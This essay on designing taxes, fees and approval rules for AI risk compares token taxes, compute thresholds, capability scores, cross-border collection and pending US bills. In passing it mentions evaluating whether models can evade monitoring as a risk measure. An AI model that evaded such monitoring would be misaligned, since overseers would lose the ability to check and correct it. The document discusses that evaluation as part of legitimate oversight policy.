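| | Publisher | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per year | 100 billion | 20 million |
| Bill before tax | $500,000 | $100 |
| Expected harm to others | $0 | $2 million |
| Token tax at 10% | $50,000 | $10 |

The publisher harms nobody but pays 5,000 times as much tax as the criminal. To charge the criminal for the full $2 million, the government would need a tax rate of 2,000,000%, and the publisher would then owe $10 billion.

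If the government has to charge everyone the same amount per token, the best it can do is

t = (h₁s₁ + h₂s₂) / (s₁ + s₂),

where h is the harm each user does per million tokens, and s is how many million tokens a year that user gives up for each $1 rise in the price. The criminal does $100,000 of harm per million tokens but barely notices the price, so let s be 0.001. The publisher does no harm and gives up 1,000 million tokens. The best tax is then 10 cents per million tokens, or 2%. It prevents $10 of harm a year and stops translations worth $5 more than they cost, so society gains $5.

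A separate tax rate for criminals would work much better, but a developer that knew which customers were criminals should close their accounts instead of taxing them.

Irwin and colleagues would also exempt tokens that one business sells to another, so that the tax falls only on final consumers. This is sensible for raising revenue, because taxing businesses' inputs distorts how they produce things. A corrective charge should have no such exemption, because an agent that damages someone's network does the same harm whether it works for a company or a private customer.

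### Counting the tokens

Even token counts can be disputed. The same sentence can contain different numbers of tokens depending on the model and the language, so Irwin and colleagues propose different rates for different families of models. They also expect companies to cheat. A company could claim that the text was divided into fewer tokens than it was, secretly answer with a cheaper model, or leave out the tokens a model uses for reasoning that the customer never sees.

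Their solution is to have the cloud company that runs the model check the developer's figures, in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own records.
2. If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used a similar method against tax evasion.
3. If that fails too, the developer has to show auditors how its model generates answers.

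Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two reliably, so for now every audit would need the third. The check is also less independent if the developer owns the data centre. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the system, because it has no token bill and no cloud company to inspect it. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international registry of advanced chips, and on monitoring built into the chips, to find such companies.

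Unlike a tax on a chip's first sale, a yearly charge depends on where the chip goes next, so a registry would need good records. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

### What training compute misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the state of the art, yet a charge that started at 10^26 operations would have missed them. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so a tax office without access to Anthropic's records would probably have charged the wrong amount.

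The figure includes the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest models having used more. He guessed that matching one of them would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the newest methods. A threshold at that level might therefore catch the most dangerous models for now, but better methods will keep lowering the compute such models need.

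In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured this effect by training small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44, nearly halving every year. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the largest models may have improved at a different rate.

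At a tax of $1 per 10^18 operations, a developer would pay $100 million for a model that took 10^26 operations to train. After a 44-fold gain in efficiency, it would pay $2.3 million for a model with the same abilities, which could do just as much harm. The government could raise the rate every year to compensate, but a company with better secret methods would still pay less than its rivals for an equally dangerous model.

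A compute tax also gives developers a reason to look for methods that need less compute. That helps if the aim is to save electricity, but it could backfire if the aim is to make dangerous models rarer, because efficient methods may spread and let smaller groups build such models too.

Still, Kaplan thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. Limiting it could slow the whole industry, even though it is a poor measure of any one model's risk. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict only the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, leaving the rest free for safety work. But companies would then have a reason to relabel capabilities work as something else. Westover and Sheffield accept that their definition will count some harmless work as capabilities work, because they think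 the opposite mistake is worse. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does.

### Measuring ability directly

A charge on capability would avoid some of these problems, but it needs a scale. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan replied that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of a broad capability index:

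| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A charge based on loss would be highest for GPT-4.5, although o1 and o3 scored higher. GPT-4o and o3 would owe about the same, although their scores differ by 22 points. Developers could also start with a smaller model and rely more on later training, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. And each company measures loss on its own data, so a tax office could not compare figures across companies.

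Kaplan prefers to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some figures of this kind, including how the company divides its compute among activities.

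Auditors have already found such work difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Tax offices routinely handle confidential records, so secrecy alone need not prevent a tax. A bigger obstacle is that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A company facing a large tax bill would argue for the interpretation that reduced the bill most.

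The problem also seems to be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Correcting behaviour and raising money

Many proposals for AI taxes don't try to measure risk, because they have another purpose. Faivre and Cen distinguish taxes that correct behaviour, taxes that redistribute AI's gains and costs, and taxes that pay for oversight. A tax can serve more than one of these purposes, but a design that suits one is often wrong for another.

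Suppose a company can release either of two versions of a product. The safe version earns $100 million and harms nobody, while the risky one earns $110 million and does $20 million of harm to others.

| | Safe version | Risky version | Company's choice | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit with no tax | $100 million | $110 million | Risky | $0 |
| Profit after a 30% profit tax | $70 million | $77 million | Risky | $33 million |
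| Profit after a charge equal to the harm | $100 million | $90 million | Safe | $0 |

The profit tax takes the same share of both profits, so it cannot change which is larger. The corrective charge prevents the harm but raises no money when it works, so a government cannot rely on it for revenue.

Faivre and Cen's survey of AI taxes, from the middle of 2026, includes one that lawmakers had approved and several proposals:

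| Measure | Status | What companies would pay on or with | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's data-centre tax | Approved by the legislature | Electricity use | Revenue, with some reason to save power |
| Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Proposed | A one-time payment in company stock | Giving the public a share of AI's gains |
| Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Proposed | Contributions from technology firms | Helping workers, building infrastructure and reducing environmental damage |

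Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for an AI tax, with attention to data centres' energy use. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives for data centres or attach conditions to them, which raises the cost of building there without a new tax. Ohio's grid tariff is a separate measure. None of these measures charges more for a more dangerous model. In Virginia, two data centres that use the same amount of electricity owe the same tax, even if one runs a chess program and the other runs a system that can write computer viruses.

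Academics have proposed charges that are more clearly corrective. Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, propose a sales tax on AI use that rises when AI puts people out of work or lowers real wages, and becomes a subsidy when wages rise. They find that a fixed tax does a lot of damage if it wrongly assumes that AI replaces workers or that it helps them. Their rule avoids this assumption by adjusting the tax to the effects observed. That is reasonable for wages, which an independent body can track and a government can adjust to, but not for catastrophes, because the rate would be corrected only after the harm was done.

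*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) comes closer to a charge for risk. Companies would get tax credits for safety research and pay surcharges for AI that endangers the public. The Internal Revenue Service, which already judges claims for research credits, would run the scheme. Here too, companies might relabel ordinary work as safety research, as Arbel recognises. The surcharge would also require someone to decide how dangerous each system is.

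### Fees that pay for the regulator

A fee to fund oversight is far easier to set, because it only has to cover the regulator's costs. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five leading AI companies, so if they split that amount equally, each would pay about $2 million a year. CAISI's parent agency requested $73 million for fiscal 2027, including an expanded CAISI, which would be less than $15 million each. By comparison, the corrective charge was $500 million a year in the earlier example of a developer with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $5 trillion loss.

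A fee this small would barely change what the companies do. It would be useful because it would fund the regulator, and more steadily than a budget that Congress has to renew every year. Revenue is a reasonable base for this kind of fee because it is easy to verify and reflects ability to pay.

Congress has also considered using revenue to decide which companies should follow safety rules. The draft Great American AI Act would require companies with more than $500 million in gross revenue to publish their safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. The threshold would spare start-ups the paperwork, but it could exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

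### Collecting across borders

Companies may move whatever a country taxes to a country that doesn't tax it, which economists call leakage. Suppose a satellite's owner owes a fee of $300,000 a year in one country but can avoid it by operating from another for an extra $100,000 a year. The owner moves, and the fee wastes $100,000 a year without raising any revenue or making the orbit safer.

Rao and colleagues would prevent this with a harmonised fee, set at the same rate in every country. Each government would collect it from its own operators and spend the money at home. In theory this loses no efficiency, because an operator's decision depends on how much it pays, not on who receives the money. Countries would have to agree on a rate, but not on how to divide a global fund. They would also need to stop one another from giving the money back, since a country that charged operators $300,000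 per satellite and paid them a subsidy of the same amount would in effect be charging nothing.

Rao and colleagues point to two precedents. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of Pacific island countries, lease tuna-fishing rights in their own waters with a common minimum price, so that none can attract fishing fleets by undercutting the others. The European Union's Emissions Trading System coordinates tradable pollution permits across its member countries. Both schemes grew out of existing institutions, and Rao and colleagues suggest that a scheme for satellites could grow out of the Outer Space Treaty.

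Members of the tuna scheme control something the fleet needs, because a boat has to enter their waters to catch the fish there. A satellite fee would lack this advantage, since nobody controls an orbit in that way. For AI, the closest equivalent to the fishing waters is a country's customers.

A government can tax AI services sold to its residents, no matter where the data centre is. Irwin and colleagues consider this a main advantage of a token tax, because a company can't avoid the tax by moving its computers, and countries without AI companies receive some of the revenue. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already have sellers collect tax on digital services at the checkout.

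The customer and the victim may live in different countries. If France taxed AI services and a neighbour did not, a criminal in the neighbouring country could use an untaxed service to rob people in France. A tax on French customers would raise money without discouraging that crime. The countries would need a common rate for harm that crosses borders, as they would for satellites.

A model that crosses the border as a file is much harder to charge for than one offered as a service. There may be no sale, and once people have copied the weights, further copies need not come from the publisher. A government can charge a publisher that has offices or assets in the country, and it can charge local cloud companies that host the model. It has little power to charge a foreign publisher that gives the model away, or a resident who runs it at home. A common charge on publishers across countries would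 help, but a single country that stayed out could supply everyone else. For services, that country could undercut the participating countries only among customers those countries couldn't reach.

Countries may also find it harder to agree on a charge for AI than on one for satellites. Operators everywhere gain from a safer orbit, so Rao and colleagues think negotiating a fee would benefit every country involved. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, while the people at risk live everywhere. Irwin and colleagues note that when European countries taxed digital services, many of them American, the United States threatened them with tariffs. They suggest that a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one alone, and cite the EU, which passed its AI Act despite American opposition. That Act regulates companies without taking a share of their revenue,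 so it may not show how the United States would respond to a tax.

### Permission instead of a price

The main bills in the US Congress rely more on government approval than on prices. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

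| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer needs | To meet government safety standards, before internal use as well as release | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

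Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, has a Republican backer. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so they would have to pay for harm afterwards as well as get permission beforehand. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

Earlier proposals would have replaced state rules. A September Senate draft would have created a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

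An approval rule has one practical advantage over a charge. A regulator that finds a serious fault can order the company to fix it before release, without first estimating the harm it would cause in dollars.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them. CAISI would still have to measure whichever it limited. A limit on inputs such as compute would miss gains from better methods, as Kaplan's figures suggest, and a limit on capabilities would face the measurement difficulties that METR describes.

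Charging for risk also requires people to do the testing. In comments on another blueprint for AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that an approval requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, which favours the SAFE AI Act's approach. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, argues instead for competing private verifiers, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law.

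Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The government could use the time to hire evaluators, and it could pay them from a fee on the companies.
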